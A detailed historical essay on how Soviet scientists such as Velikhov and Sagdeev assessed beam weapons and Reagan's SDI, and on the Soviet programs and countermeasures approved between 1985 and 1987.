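Soviet scientists had been arguing about beam weapons for more than a decade before Reagan's speech. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), Velikhov wrote that some of them proposed in the late 1960s to destroy incoming warheads with lasers or charged-particle beams. Warheads are poor targets for a beam because they are small and hard to find. They are also built to survive the heat of re-entry, so the beam has to stay on them for a long time. The air interferes with a beam of the necessary power.

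Artsimovich led the opposition, but the work continued until critics of the program, at Khariton's insistence, sent the government a frank report. By Velikhov's account, the government then stopped the program, around the time of the ABM Treaty in 1972. Podvig gives a later date in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* Using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defense industry, he found that the main laser program, Terra-3, continued until 1978 and ended because the lasers could not do what intercepting a warhead required. If so, the critics were right in the early 1970s, but the state funded experiments for several more years before agreeing with them.

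In 1969 Gersh Budker, a designer of particle accelerators, proposed putting particle-beam weapons in space. Artsimovich and another academician, Boris Konstantinov, defeated the idea inside the Academy. Velikhov later compared these debates to a vaccination, because they had prepared Soviet scientists for similar ideas from the United States.

### Chelomei's orbiting interceptors

Vladimir Chelomei, a leading designer of rockets and missiles, proposed a different system, which would put interceptor missiles in orbit to attack American missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. He took the plan directly to Brezhnev, so the discussion was tense. Vitali Shabanov, a deputy defense minister, chaired the commission that reviewed it, and Velikhov took part.

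The commission rejected the system as too expensive and too vulnerable. Satellites in low orbit are always moving, so most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Sagdeev explained this problem in discussing a similar American scheme in War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Roald Sagdeev, 1987* (1987). A platform carrying small rockets has to be within about a thousand kilometers of a missile to catch it early in flight, so the defender needs a great many platforms, most of which will be useless in any given attack. The enemy can also work out their orbits in advance and shoot at them.

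Velikhov told Spencer that he was "commissioned to look at this", that his group "found all the holes in it", and that they stopped the work in 1979. In his 1989 article, he dated the proposal to around 1980 and credited several scientists and military experts. The earlier account, in the article, is more modest and probably fairer, since Shabanov was in charge. The military experts' support also matters because, when Velikhov argued against missile defense a few years later, he faced a defense industry that wanted the work and officials who feared falling behind the Americans.

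He thought the Soviet Union had narrowly avoided a mistake. If it had begun building Chelomei's system, it would have spent enormous sums and given Reagan an excellent argument for an American one.

### The week before Reagan's speech

Nikolai Inozemtsev, who directed a Moscow institute for international relations, brought Velikhov into regular talks with American scientists. The US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980, and the Soviet Academy created a counterpart, which Velikhov chaired from 1982. The two groups met about twice a year, even though the American academy had suspended its joint seminars over Sakharov's exile. The meetings let the superpowers discuss nuclear weapons when official relations were very poor. Velikhov and Garwin also talked about cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000.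 The Soviet Union then had about 30,000 warheads and the United States about 20,000.

In March 1983 the Soviet group met CISAC in Washington to discuss weapons in space. Velikhov remembered warning the Americans that someone might revive the idea of a space-based defense, as Chelomei had done, and being told that it would never happen. But Sagdeev said in an interview for War and Peace in the Nuclear Age that nobody at the meeting had any hint of Reagan's coming speech, and that the delegation learned of it from newspapers on the flight home. At first they thought there had been some misunderstanding.

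On 23 March Reagan had called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". On the plane, the Soviet group decided to study whether that was possible. Within a month the members of the Academy discussed the plan. Velikhov wrote that the discussion was difficult because they were bound by secrecy rules and the government had not yet taken a position, so they could not use all their arguments.

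### The moratorium on anti-satellite tests

The scientists got quicker results on the narrower question of anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union already had one, and the United States was developing a better one. *Space weapons*, a pair of articles by Garwin, Pike and Velikhov published in May 1984, described both. The Soviet weapon went into orbit on a large rocket and exploded near its target. Its crew might have to wait up to a day for the target's path to pass near the launch site. With radar guidance it had succeeded in 10 of 14 tests, but a newer version with optical guidance had succeeded at most once in six. The American weapon was a small rocket fired from an F-15 fighter. The fighter could fly to a suitable launch point, and the rocket could reach its target in about a tenth of the time.

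Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote a petition against space weapons in February 1983, and Andropov replied to the American scientists on 27 April. After returning from Washington, Velikhov discussed halting tests with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff. In August Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko sent the United Nations a draft treaty to ban weapons in space.

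Velikhov considered this an important success. Podvig agrees that scientists influenced the decision, but he sees the moratorium as a continuation of earlier Soviet efforts to ban such weapons, not a response to SDI, whose scale Soviet leaders did not yet understand. None of the roughly 20 meetings that the Military-Industrial Commission held in the third quarter of 1983 dealt with the American plan.

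The Soviet Union gave up little in the moratorium, since it stopped testing a rather clumsy weapon just as the Americans were about to test a better one. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* objected that the radar-guided version was still available for use. The moratorium also allowed design work to continue, and in November 1984 the Soviet government approved its own fighter-launched interceptor.

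Still, both countries gained something. FAS had urged the Reagan administration to join a moratorium on tests against objects in space, because without such tests neither country could perfect the homing sensors, which were the hardest part. The administration refused, but Congress cut off money for these tests from 1985, and in 1988 the Pentagon abandoned the F-15 weapon. Velikhov had hoped for more in the summer of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and he felt this ended the chance of an early improvement in relations. Andropov was by then very ill.

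### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

At a conference in Moscow in May 1983, Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He later told Spencer that two American groups, FAS and the Union of Concerned Scientists, did not want to work with the official Academy. The Committee gave them another partner, though its leaders were senior members of the Academy or its institutes. Velikhov was its chairman, and his deputies were Sagdeev and Andrei Kokoshin, a political and military analyst at the Institute of USA and Canada Studies.

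Velikhov and his colleagues also wrote an open letter to American scientists, asking whether they had changed their minds about missile defense since the ABM Treaty. FAS replied that it wanted the treaty "strengthened rather than weakened" (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, 2026). This exchange led to the FAS visit to Moscow in November, when Velikhov met the Americans at the airport wearing a Princeton tie. In December he spoke at a Senate forum in Washington on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and chill the Earth. The Committee had published its own climate calculations on the subject.

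The Committee's independence can reasonably be questioned. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (1984), von Hippel wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss the Committee as just another propaganda vehicle, because its leaders were serious about arms control. But he also noticed that its information was one-sided. The Committee took its data on weapons from American magazines such as *Aviation Week*, and the Soviet Union published nothing comparable. Joint discussions therefore dealt mostly with American weapons, which lent some support to the official Soviet claim that Moscow only reacted to Washington. In 1983, nobody in the Committee could publicly describe Terra-3 or Chelomei's plan, although both would have strengthened its case.

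### How many missiles a space laser could stop

Sagdeev and Kokoshin led the Committee's study of SDI. The first drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and a longer report followed in 1984. Its title page, attached to the CIA's *Letter to John Holmfield (Sanitized)* (1985), lists experts on physics, engineering and foreign policy, with two retired generals as consultants. In 1986 the Committee published a book on the subject, *Weaponry in space*.

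The study concentrated on lasers that would destroy missiles soon after launch, while their engines were still burning. This is the best time to attack a missile with ten warheads, since one hit destroys all ten. A laser beam crosses thousands of kilometers in about a hundredth of a second, during which the missile moves only a few dozen meters. But the laser has to heat the missile enough to damage it and then turn to the next one.

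Velikhov summarized the results in his half of *Space weapons*. The most advanced candidate was a laser that burned hydrogen and fluorine. The group assumed that within eight to ten years the United States could develop a 5-megawatt version with a mirror four meters wide. It imagined 18 orbiting stations equipped with this laser, two in range of the Soviet launch sites at any moment.

| | Early system | System able to stop a mass launch |
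|---|---|---|
| Laser power | 5 megawatts | 60 megawatts |
| Mirror diameter | 4 meters | 15 meters |
| Fuel | 45 metric tons | 700 to 800 metric tons |
| Missiles destroyed in 100 seconds | about 15 | 1,000 |

If two stations destroy 15 missiles in 100 seconds, each station spends about 13 seconds on a missile. To destroy 1,000 in the same time, each would have only a fifth of a second per missile, so the stations would need far brighter beams. A wider mirror focuses light into a smaller spot, so the energy reaching each square centimeter of the target rises with the laser's power and with the square of the mirror's diameter. By the group's figures, the larger stations would be about 170 times as bright as the early ones. They would also need a new launcher much bigger than the space shuttle.

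The early system would destroy more missiles, up to 100 in 15 minutes, if the Soviet Union fired them gradually, which it would have no reason to do.

The group judged neutral-particle accelerators to be less advanced than lasers, and thought that both they and microwave generators would take much more work. It was also critical of X-ray lasers, which would draw their energy from a nuclear explosion.

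### Cheaper ways to defeat the defense

The estimates above assumed unmodified Soviet missiles. The group thought it feasible to protect the missiles against 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimeter, which would make the early lasers useless. Even the large system would need three or four times as much power and mirrors two or three times as wide to overcome still better protection.

Podvig lists several other measures that Soviet and American specialists discussed. Designers could make a missile spin, so that the laser would heat its whole circumference instead of one side. By simple geometry, the beam would then need to stay on the missile about three times as long. New engines could burn out sooner and shorten the boost phase, when a missile is easiest to see and hit. If the boost phase lasts half as long, the defender needs roughly twice as many lasers in range to destroy the same number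 of missiles. After the boost phase, the defense has to find small warheads among decoys, the problem Sakharov had described in 1968. The attacker could also blind the defense's sensors or make warheads harder to detect.

The stations themselves were an even better target. Sagdeev pointed out that their orbits would be known long in advance and that there might be only one or two hundred stations. Unlike warheads, which have thick protection for re-entry, space lasers depend on large, delicate mirrors and sensors. He estimated that one country could destroy the other's stations with less than one percent of the firepower of a full space defense. An attacker would need to destroy only enough stations to open a gap above its launch sites and send its missiles through.

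Velikhov then considered how reliable the defense would have to be. Suppose 1,000 missiles carry ten warheads each and meet three layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of what reaches it. Ten of the 10,000 warheads would get through. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe, but any government would prefer ten to 10,000, so this example does not show that the defense is pointless. The calculation assumes, however, that the layers fail independently. If a fault in shared computers disabled two of them, 1,000 warheads would get through.

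The group put the cost of a single layer, with at least 50 stations, at about $400 billion. It estimated that countermeasures would cost one or two percent as much, or $4 billion to $8 billion. Garwin and his coauthor John Pike gave a similar American estimate of about $500 billion for the space-based part of a defense.

The estimate of one or two percent is the most important number in the argument and one of the least certain, because Velikhov did not say how the group had calculated it. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were quite wrong. If the countermeasures cost ten times as much, the Soviet Union would still spend a fifth or less of what the United States spent. Soviet designers would also have to replace or modernize their missiles eventually, and could add some of these features then.

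### Why a defense that would not work was dangerous

In June 1984, *The Washington Post* published an article by Velikhov on why the Soviet Union did not simply let the United States waste its money on SDI if the program was hopeless. An editor, Robert Kaiser, had told him that Soviet authors took half a year to deliver anything, so Velikhov wrote the piece overnight and had friends at the Soviet embassy translate it. By Velikhov's account, Kaiser then needed three months to get permission to publish it.

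He answered that a poor defense could still encourage a first strike. A shield that can stop 1,000 warheads is almost useless against an attack by 10,000. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 9,000 of those warheads, the shield might stop the remaining 1,000. The other country, knowing this, might fire in a crisis before it lost its missiles. Velikhov thought the danger would be even greater if both countries had shields, because each could hope to gain by striking first. Sagdeev added that each shield could destroy the other almost instantly.

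The two parts of Velikhov's case are in some tension. If cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield, enough Soviet missiles would get through even after an American first strike, and the Americans would gain nothing by attacking. Velikhov's reply, in effect, was that leaders act on what they believe. He wrote that a shield would create "the illusion of advantages" in striking first. That illusion would be dangerous in a crisis even if it was mistaken.

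A shield would also lead both countries to build more missiles long before any crisis, as Sakharov had warned in 1967. Velikhov expected more cruise missiles in particular, which fly too low for a space-based defense to stop and which satellites can hardly count. Testing the system would threaten the ABM Treaty, the only ratified agreement on strategic arms still in effect.

By 1986 some American officials had stopped promising a perfect shield and said instead that a limited one would help keep the peace, because an attacker could not be sure which of its warheads would arrive. Velikhov rejected this argument in *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986* (1986), from War and Peace in the Nuclear Age. He said the other country would always see a limited defense as a means of weakening its retaliation.

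The American argument is stronger for interceptors that protect only missile silos, because these make retaliation more certain and give their owner little reason to attack. Velikhov's argument applies much better to a shield over a whole country, which Reagan had proposed. It also applied to Soviet plans. The Soviet Union still kept a missile defense around Moscow, as the ABM Treaty allowed, and Sagdeev said he did not find this a very intelligent approach.

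### The classified review

Velikhov also chaired an official study that could use secret Soviet data. He told Spencer that Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister, asked him at the end of 1983 to lead the group. Podvig writes that the Military-Industrial Commission set it up shortly after Reagan's speech, with scientists, officers and defense industry representatives. Velikhov was speaking from memory 14 years later, while Podvig's sources include a former participant in Soviet arms control decisions and a December 1986 memo. The accounts may describe the same decision, since Ustinov was the most powerful man in Soviet weapons policy and could have asked for a study that the Commission then organized. The military also carried out its own studies.

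The review's main conclusion was that neither country was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. Velikhov said in 1997 that the report was still classified. He called it fair and compared it to a skeptical study that the American physicist Ashton Carter wrote for Congress. Podvig considers it almost certain that its findings were close to those of the Committee's public reports, which would mean that the Soviet scientists told their own government much the same thing they told foreigners.

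But a report like this could help people who disagreed with Velikhov's committee. Its recommendation for more research on beam weapons was sensible if the country wanted to avoid surprises, but the defense industry could also use it to ask for money. If the Americans might have a prototype by 2000, a nervous official could conclude that the Soviet Union had to start work at once. The committee had answered a technical question, and the industry did not normally consider whether a new weapon would make war more likely.

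### What Velikhov told Gorbachev

Velikhov had trouble persuading officials of the first part of his case, that SDI would not work. He recalled that the Central Committee and the ministries of defense and foreign affairs thought the Americans were so strong and so far ahead that they would build the system whatever the obstacles. They pressed this view on Mikhail Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it", Velikhov told Spencer.

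He had been much less frank in public. In his 1986 television interview he said that the Soviet Union had no private arms makers and so no strong groups with an interest in the arms race. But Podvig's documents show that the Soviet defense industry welcomed SDI as a chance to advance its own projects, and Velikhov, who had sat on commissions with its representatives, must have known this. Although he could advise Soviet leaders against a weapon, he could hardly tell American viewers who in Moscow wanted to build it.

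Velikhov had unusual access to Gorbachev. The two had known each other since their student days, according to von Hippel and colleagues, and in December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev to London for his meeting with Margaret Thatcher. Velikhov became a close adviser to Gorbachev after the trip, and Gorbachev became General Secretary in March 1985.

That year Velikhov urged him not to build a Soviet version of SDI. He proposed an "asymmetric" response instead, in which the Soviet Union would wait to see whether the United States deployed a defense and, if it did, use cheaper means to defeat it. Sagdeev's studies for the Committee recommended the same policy. This advice had an advantage over calling SDI nonsense, because even an official who believed in American technology could accept it. The Soviet Union would save its money if the system failed and still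 have an affordable answer if it worked.

The proposal was also vague enough to justify quite different policies. *How Gorbachev and Velikhov slowed the nuclear arms race* (Physics Today, 2009), a summary of the journalist David Hoffman's account, describes one option as building more missiles to overwhelm the defense. Gorbachev preferred to persuade Reagan to give up SDI in exchange for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Sagdeev acknowledged that research on countermeasures would use much the same lasers and rockets as research on a shield, though on a smaller scale. A laser laboratory could therefore ask for money under either policy.

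Velikhov believed that Gorbachev understood the argument. But the defense industry had also been preparing a proposal, and on 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved large research programs for a missile defense of its own.

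## 1985 to 1988: Soviet programs to match or defeat SDI

Podvig found that on 15 July 1985 the Central Committee and the government approved a plan drawn up by missile designers. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of Velikhov's influence, in which he persuaded Gorbachev not to match SDI. The journalist David Hoffman, who used the same collection of papers as Podvig, did much to spread that account. He writes in *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI* that the designers brought Gorbachev a grandiose plan that summer, Velikhov suggested an asymmetric response, and Gorbachev chose not to build a Soviet SDI.

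The papers belonged to Vitalii Kataev, a former rocket designer who joined the Central Committee's staff in 1974. He kept copies of official documents and took detailed notes at meetings. Hoffman (2011), in *The Dead Hand*, counts more than 10,000 pages, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California. The papers are good evidence of what the ministries proposed and what the leaders approved, but weaker on what Velikhov told Gorbachev in private.

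The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 1985 the leaders approved research and development but did not commit to deploying anything. They wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered missile defense. In 1987 they let the orbiting laser and the other beam weapon projects lapse, though several anti-satellite projects continued. It is unclear whether Velikhov influenced either decision.

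### What the leaders approved

The July decision set up two large programs. D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defenses. It centered on A-135, a new missile defense for Moscow, and two successors, but also included short-range defenses for missile silos. One of these, Sambo, would apparently have used metal rods to destroy warheads just above a silo, so the silo would still have had to survive a nuclear blast.

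SK-1000 was closer to what Reagan had in mind. It belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which was responsible for missiles and spacecraft. It included anti-satellite weapons, research on beams that could destroy missiles in flight, and studies of weapons that could hit the ground from space. It also included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite program, as well as the Mir space station and navigation satellites.

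| Project | Purpose | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 (D-20) | Defend Moscow against missiles | First approved in 1978 | Interceptors deployed 1990–1992 |
| Skif (SK-1000) | Attack satellites with an orbiting laser | Begun in 1976 | Work stopped in 1987 |
| Kaskad (SK-1000) | Attack satellites with orbiting interceptors | Begun in 1976 | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
| Kamin (SK-1000) | Place mines in space | New | Probably ended soon after 1991 |
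| Naryad-V (SK-1000) | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from silos | New | One test flight of the interceptor, in November 1990 |

Most of the projects in the two programs were older than the July decision. Hoffman found that some had produced nothing or had nearly been abandoned. Podvig suspects that the industry packaged its ordinary space projects with the anti-SDI work to get more reliable funding. The estimated cost ran into tens of billions of rubles, but the state was already paying for many of these projects, so that figure is not a measure of how much new money Gorbachev agreed to spend.

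### Why the skeptics lost in 1985

The classified review that Velikhov chaired did not rule out the industry's plan. An official could accept the review's doubts about beam weapons and still vote for a program that promised only a technical base by 1995.

Some political and military leaders worried that missile defenses would make war more likely, but they had no worked-out alternative, while the industry had a list of projects with dates and costs. Velikhov's asymmetric response was still mostly an idea. Arms control did not look promising either, since Washington was openly discussing whether to stop observing SALT II, the treaty that limited long-range missiles.

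In early 1985 the KGB told its officers abroad to give priority to American military plans, including those for space. Kataev recalled that his office then received about ten cables a day on political, military and technical matters, and that 30 to 40 percent of them dealt with SDI and missile defense. Many were only press clippings. Nobody could say for certain that SDI would fail, so the officers reported that it might work.

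Gorbachev had been in office for only four months. Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that until early 1986 he was still trying to appease the military, the KGB and the defense industry. Refusing their largest request in his first summer would have conflicted with that aim.

At a Moscow news conference in December 1985, a reporter asked whether the Soviet Union would try to match SDI. Velikhov answered that his country was not getting involved in "any adventures" of that kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. Soviet leaders had approved SK-1000 five months earlier, and Velikhov, given his position, probably knew about it. In October, Reagan had told American radio listeners that the Soviets had long been doing advanced research on their own version of SDI. He was right about the research, but he also repeated a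 forecast that they might have an advanced defense in space by the end of the century, and they were far from having one.

### The Skif-DM spacecraft

Skif had begun as a plan to shoot down American missiles from orbit. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, the Defense Ministry decided that this was beyond Soviet technology and told the designers to attack satellites instead. By 1984 they still had no laser suitable for space. That August the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, with a one-megawatt gas laser that engineers had tested on a transport aircraft. The Committee of Soviet Scientists had assumed five megawatts even for an early, ineffective American system.

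After the July 1985 decision, the industry had to fly something in 1986. That was too soon for the laser, so the designers planned a mockup, Skif-DM. The builders of a new heavy rocket, Energiya, also needed a payload because the Soviet space shuttle was late, and the mockup gave them one. More than 70 firms worked on Skif. The finished spacecraft was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons.

Skif-DM carried no laser weapon, but it was designed to release inflatable targets and track them with a radar and a low-power laser. It would also test a way of venting laser exhaust. A powerful gas laser gives off a lot of hot gas, which can push a spacecraft off its aim, so the engineers used deflectors to reduce the push. They expected American analysts to recognize carbon dioxide as laser exhaust, so they chose a mixture of xenon and krypton to make the test look like a geophysics experiment.

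The launch slipped into 1987, partly because workers had to modify the launch pad. Meanwhile, Gorbachev had demanded at Reykjavik that Reagan keep SDI tests in the laboratory. A Soviet test of laser weapon components in orbit would have made that demand very awkward. Early in 1987 (January according to Smithsonian magazine, February according to Podvig), the authorities cancelled the tracking and exhaust experiments. An order to remove some of the targets came when the spacecraft was already on the pad. Engineers objected that working around a fueled rocket was dangerous, so the targets stayed. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment.

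Energiya took off on 15 May 1987 and worked perfectly. Skif-DM was mounted with its engines facing forward because its control section could not withstand the vibration near the rocket's engines. It had to turn 180 degrees before firing them. A software error made it keep turning, and when the engines fired, they drove it back into the atmosphere and it fell into the Pacific. The Soviet news agency TASS, whose statement appears in *The Polyus's flight*, admitted that the payload had not reached orbit but described Energiya as a launcher for scientific work.

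All work on Skif-D had stopped by September, although nobody formally cancelled it. Soviet officials rarely cancelled projects formally. A project that lost political support usually slowed down as its money ran out.

Smithsonian magazine attributes the end of Skif to the crash and the expense, both of which helped the project's opponents. Podvig emphasizes the negotiations with the United States more, and the order of events supports him, since the leaders had removed the experiments months before the crash. A successful flight might still have prolonged the project. But the craft was far from a working battle station. Dwayne Day and Robert Kennedy, who wrote the Smithsonian article, later called it "a prototype of a prototype" in The Space Review's *Plagiarism in several space history articles*.

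The ground-based program slowed too. Studies in 1987 suggested that A-135 and its successors could do much less than their supporters had claimed in 1985, and the military wrote performance requirements that no designer could meet. The coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles also removed one of A-135's main tasks, stopping up to 35 American Pershing II missiles based in Europe.

### Cheaper programs to defeat a shield

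On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures to an American missile defense. It also asked the Defense Ministry what forces the country should have if the superpowers agreed on cuts. The results went to the Defense Council, the leadership's committee on military policy, in July 1987. The Central Committee and the government approved them soon afterwards.

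The Soviet countermeasures to SDI consisted of two programs. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help Soviet missiles get through a missile defense. It included faster-burning engines, rotating missile bodies, heat-absorbing coatings, new decoys and warheads that could maneuver. Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R") would attack the defense's satellites. It brought together two anti-satellite weapons already in development and proposed a new non-nuclear interceptor that would let Moscow's missile defense system hit satellites in low orbit.

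An earlier program, SP-2000, had already covered modernizing Soviet missiles and many of the same countermeasures. But in 1987 the leaders had a detailed set of measures that mostly used proven technology.

The modular missile was a proposal to keep a laser from destroying all of a missile's warheads with one hit soon after launch. Soviet designers studied a version of their largest missile, the SS-18, whose first stage would carry eight second stages instead of one. Once the first stage burned out, the defense would face eight targets, each with its own engine and one or two of the missile's ten warheads.

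The Committee of Soviet Scientists had imagined a huge laser system in which each station would have a fifth of a second per missile to stop a launch of 1,000. If every missile split into eight, the stations would face 8,000 targets and have only a fortieth of a second for each. Splitting helps most if it happens before the missile climbs high enough for the defense to reach it. A poster in Kataev's papers therefore compares the lowest altitudes at which interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could hit a missile.

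Kataev also recorded a cruder idea of putting 38 warheads on each SS-18. That would give the later layers of a defense many more warheads to stop, but a laser could still destroy all 38 with one hit early in the missile's flight. It would also have been a poor way to start negotiations on cuts, and Gorbachev did not approve it. A modular missile would not need extra warheads, and the project itself estimated no significant loss in the weight such a missile could deliver. Nobody built one, so those estimates remain untested.

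### What the countermeasures cost

Podvig (2013) wrote that, by Soviet estimates, technical countermeasures would cost no more than five percent as much as the Soviet version of SDI. His later paper gives figures for Kontseptsiya-R alone, which would cost about five percent as much as D-20, less than one percent as much as SK-1000, and less than one percent as much as the two combined. These figures exclude the changes to missiles under Protivodeystviye. The comparison also makes the countermeasures look cheaper because SK-1000 included the space shuttle and most of the satellite program. Still, attacking a few satellites would clearly cost far less than building a space-based shield.

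The Soviet Union did not have to pay for most of the measures at once. If the United States deployed a defense, designers could build them into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s. A memo of January 1987 examined several scenarios, including one in which both countries halved their forces and the United States then withdrew from every treaty. Even in that case, the military could tell the leaders how it would respond.

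Podvig thinks this made it much easier for the leaders to accept cuts without first getting limits on SDI. The dates support him only in part. Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from SDI in February 1987, five months before the Defense Council received the finished programs. The studies had been under way since October, so he may have known roughly what they would conclude, but the approved plans cannot explain that decision. They are more relevant to long-range missiles, which Soviet negotiators kept linking to SDI until 1989.

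### Why Moscow feared a shield that would not work

Kataev recalled colleagues who had heard Velikhov's case asking why Americans, who were famous for being practical, would spend so much on something that would fail. Some suspected a bluff, like a Hollywood village made of plywood. A few thought SDI was a disguised subsidy for American arms companies, which would also produce a new generation of advanced weapons. Hoffman thinks the Soviet analysts were assuming that the United States worked like their own country.

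American analysts at the time had other explanations. They thought Soviet leaders had great faith in American technology and felt betrayed because the Americans had talked them into the ABM Treaty and now wanted to abandon its logic. They also thought SDI threatened the Soviet Union's hard-won status as an equal superpower. Velikhov's own explanation was that even an imperfect defense could encourage a first strike.

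Westwick adds that Soviet officials feared the United States might use orbiting lasers to attack the ground, a fear that most histories have ignored. They usually called SDI "space-strike weapons", and in June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Americans were really developing a new offensive weapon. Albert Latter, who had written *Our Nuclear Future* with Teller, reached a similar conclusion that year. He and Ernest Martinelli calculated that lasers strong enough for missile defense could set cities on fire within minutes.

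In March 1986, three physicists from CISAC, the arms control committee of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences, briefed the State Department on laser attacks against ground targets. They thought such attacks were technically possible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Lasers would be inefficient at starting fires and useless against missile silos, although they could blind people over large areas. The physicists concluded that nobody would want to use lasers this way. This did not reassure Soviet officials, who judged a weapon by what it could do.

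Velikhov's colleagues had contributed to the fear that SDI could be used to attack targets on the ground. The Committee's 1984 report predicted that SDI would fail as a defense, but its chapter on attacking the ground from space suggested that it might work as an offensive weapon. Hardening missiles would not protect cities from lasers. Anti-satellite weapons would help against both missile defenses and attacks from space, which may be one reason work on them outlasted many other projects.

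Podvig's explanation concerns Gorbachev. The defense industry told him that the Soviet Union could not reduce its missiles while SDI continued, and it used SDI to promote its own space weapons. If Reagan agreed to limit SDI, Gorbachev could refuse both demands. In effect, he was asking the United States to help him restrain his own industry. This is an inference about his motives, but it fits his behavior well. In March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should be so afraid of SDI, yet he went to Reykjavik that October determined to stop it. Westwick's explanation works better for the General Staff, whose doctrine linked offense and defense and which had long feared a surprise attack.

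### Whether SDI strained the Soviet economy

Some Americans believe that SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union by forcing it into a race it could not afford. Gerold Yonas, the program's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, Lazzari (2008) writes that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate, but that he would probably have tried to end the Cold War without it.

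Podvig found no sign that the Soviet response added much to the burden of military spending. Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he looked mainly at what the industry built and tested. The most expensive items, such as the Moscow defense and the Energiya rocket, were older than SDI. Most of the rest existed only on paper. Skif-DM did cost real money and labor, but it was one spacecraft made partly from existing hardware.

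It is harder to rule out that Gorbachev feared the cost of a full arms race. Podvig points out that shifting resources to the civilian economy did not become a prominent subject in the Kataev papers until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. But Hoffman quotes Gorbachev in early 1986 as wanting to avoid impoverishing the country further through defense spending. He was evidently thinking about the cost of an arms race by then, even if his officials were not yet holding meetings about it. This supports Lazzari's modest claim, but it does not show that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, which never paid for a system like the one Reagan wanted.

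SDI prompted some Soviet spending on offensive missiles, which its supporters had hoped to discourage. In February 1987 the government approved Albatros, a project for a missile with a gliding warhead that could evade defenses. The missile itself was not approved, but designers flew the glider in 1990. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American missile defense plan.

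### How Velikhov's advice became policy

Velikhov did not prevent the July 1985 decision. He may have helped limit it to research, but the Soviet government often funded research without promising to deploy the result, and no known document credits him with this. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, call him the most important technical contributor to Gorbachev's efforts to end the arms race. That may be true of his work as a whole, but Podvig does not connect him personally with the decisions of 1987, when the government adopted something close to the policy he had recommended two years earlier.

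By then more people had reasons to agree with Velikhov. Gorbachev wanted an agreement with Reagan, and Soviet space weapons were an obstacle. Eduard Shevardnadze had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister in 1985, and the Foreign Ministry set up a scientific council with experts from the Academy. According to Westwick, these experts could challenge technical claims by the Soviet military and defense industry as well as by the Americans. Velikhov was also not alone in making the case to Gorbachev. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel 2013) describes a group of three physicists and a historian whom Gorbachev listened to.

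The defense industry could also accept the change. The Ministry of General Machine Building, which had run SK-1000, now ran Protivodeystviye, and the Ministry of Radio Industry ran both D-20 and Kontseptsiya-R. The ministries lost some very large projects, but the new policy gave them other work and did not require them to admit that the old projects had been a mistake.

The defense industry could still defeat the Foreign Ministry when it cared enough about a program. In 1989 and 1990, to strengthen their position in negotiations, the diplomats tried several times to cancel IS-MU, an improved version of the old anti-satellite weapon. The industry replied that the country might need it to destroy American missile defense satellites, or as a bargaining chip. IS-MU entered service in April 1991.

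## 1986 to 1987: the decision to separate missile cuts from SDI

In the winter of 1986–87, Gorbachev was refusing to cut nuclear missiles unless Reagan also limited SDI, which Reagan would not do. Sakharov and Velikhov were both working on whether to keep this condition. At a forum that Velikhov organized in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to drop it. Twelve days after the forum opened, the Politburo dropped part of it. The people involved later gave conflicting accounts of who had persuaded whom.

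### What Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, they discussed halving their strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could strike the other. They also discussed intermediate-range missiles, which could reach targets across Europe but not across the Atlantic. Gorbachev accepted the "zero option", originally an American proposal, under which both countries would remove these missiles from Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1987) called the proposal a public relations swindle, because the Soviet Union had so many more missiles to dismantle that nobody had expected it to agree.

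In return, Gorbachev wanted a limit on SDI. According to von Hippel, he insisted that Reagan promise to stay within the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Soviet side also wanted the United States to confine its work on SDI to laboratories. Reagan refused. Gorbachev would agree to the missile cuts only with the limit on SDI, so the two men went home without an agreement.

The package made some military sense for strategic missiles. Suppose an American defense could stop 2,000 warheads. If the Soviet Union fired 10,000, 8,000 would get through, but if cuts had left it with 5,000, only 3,000 would. A Soviet planner would therefore want to limit the defense before giving up missiles.

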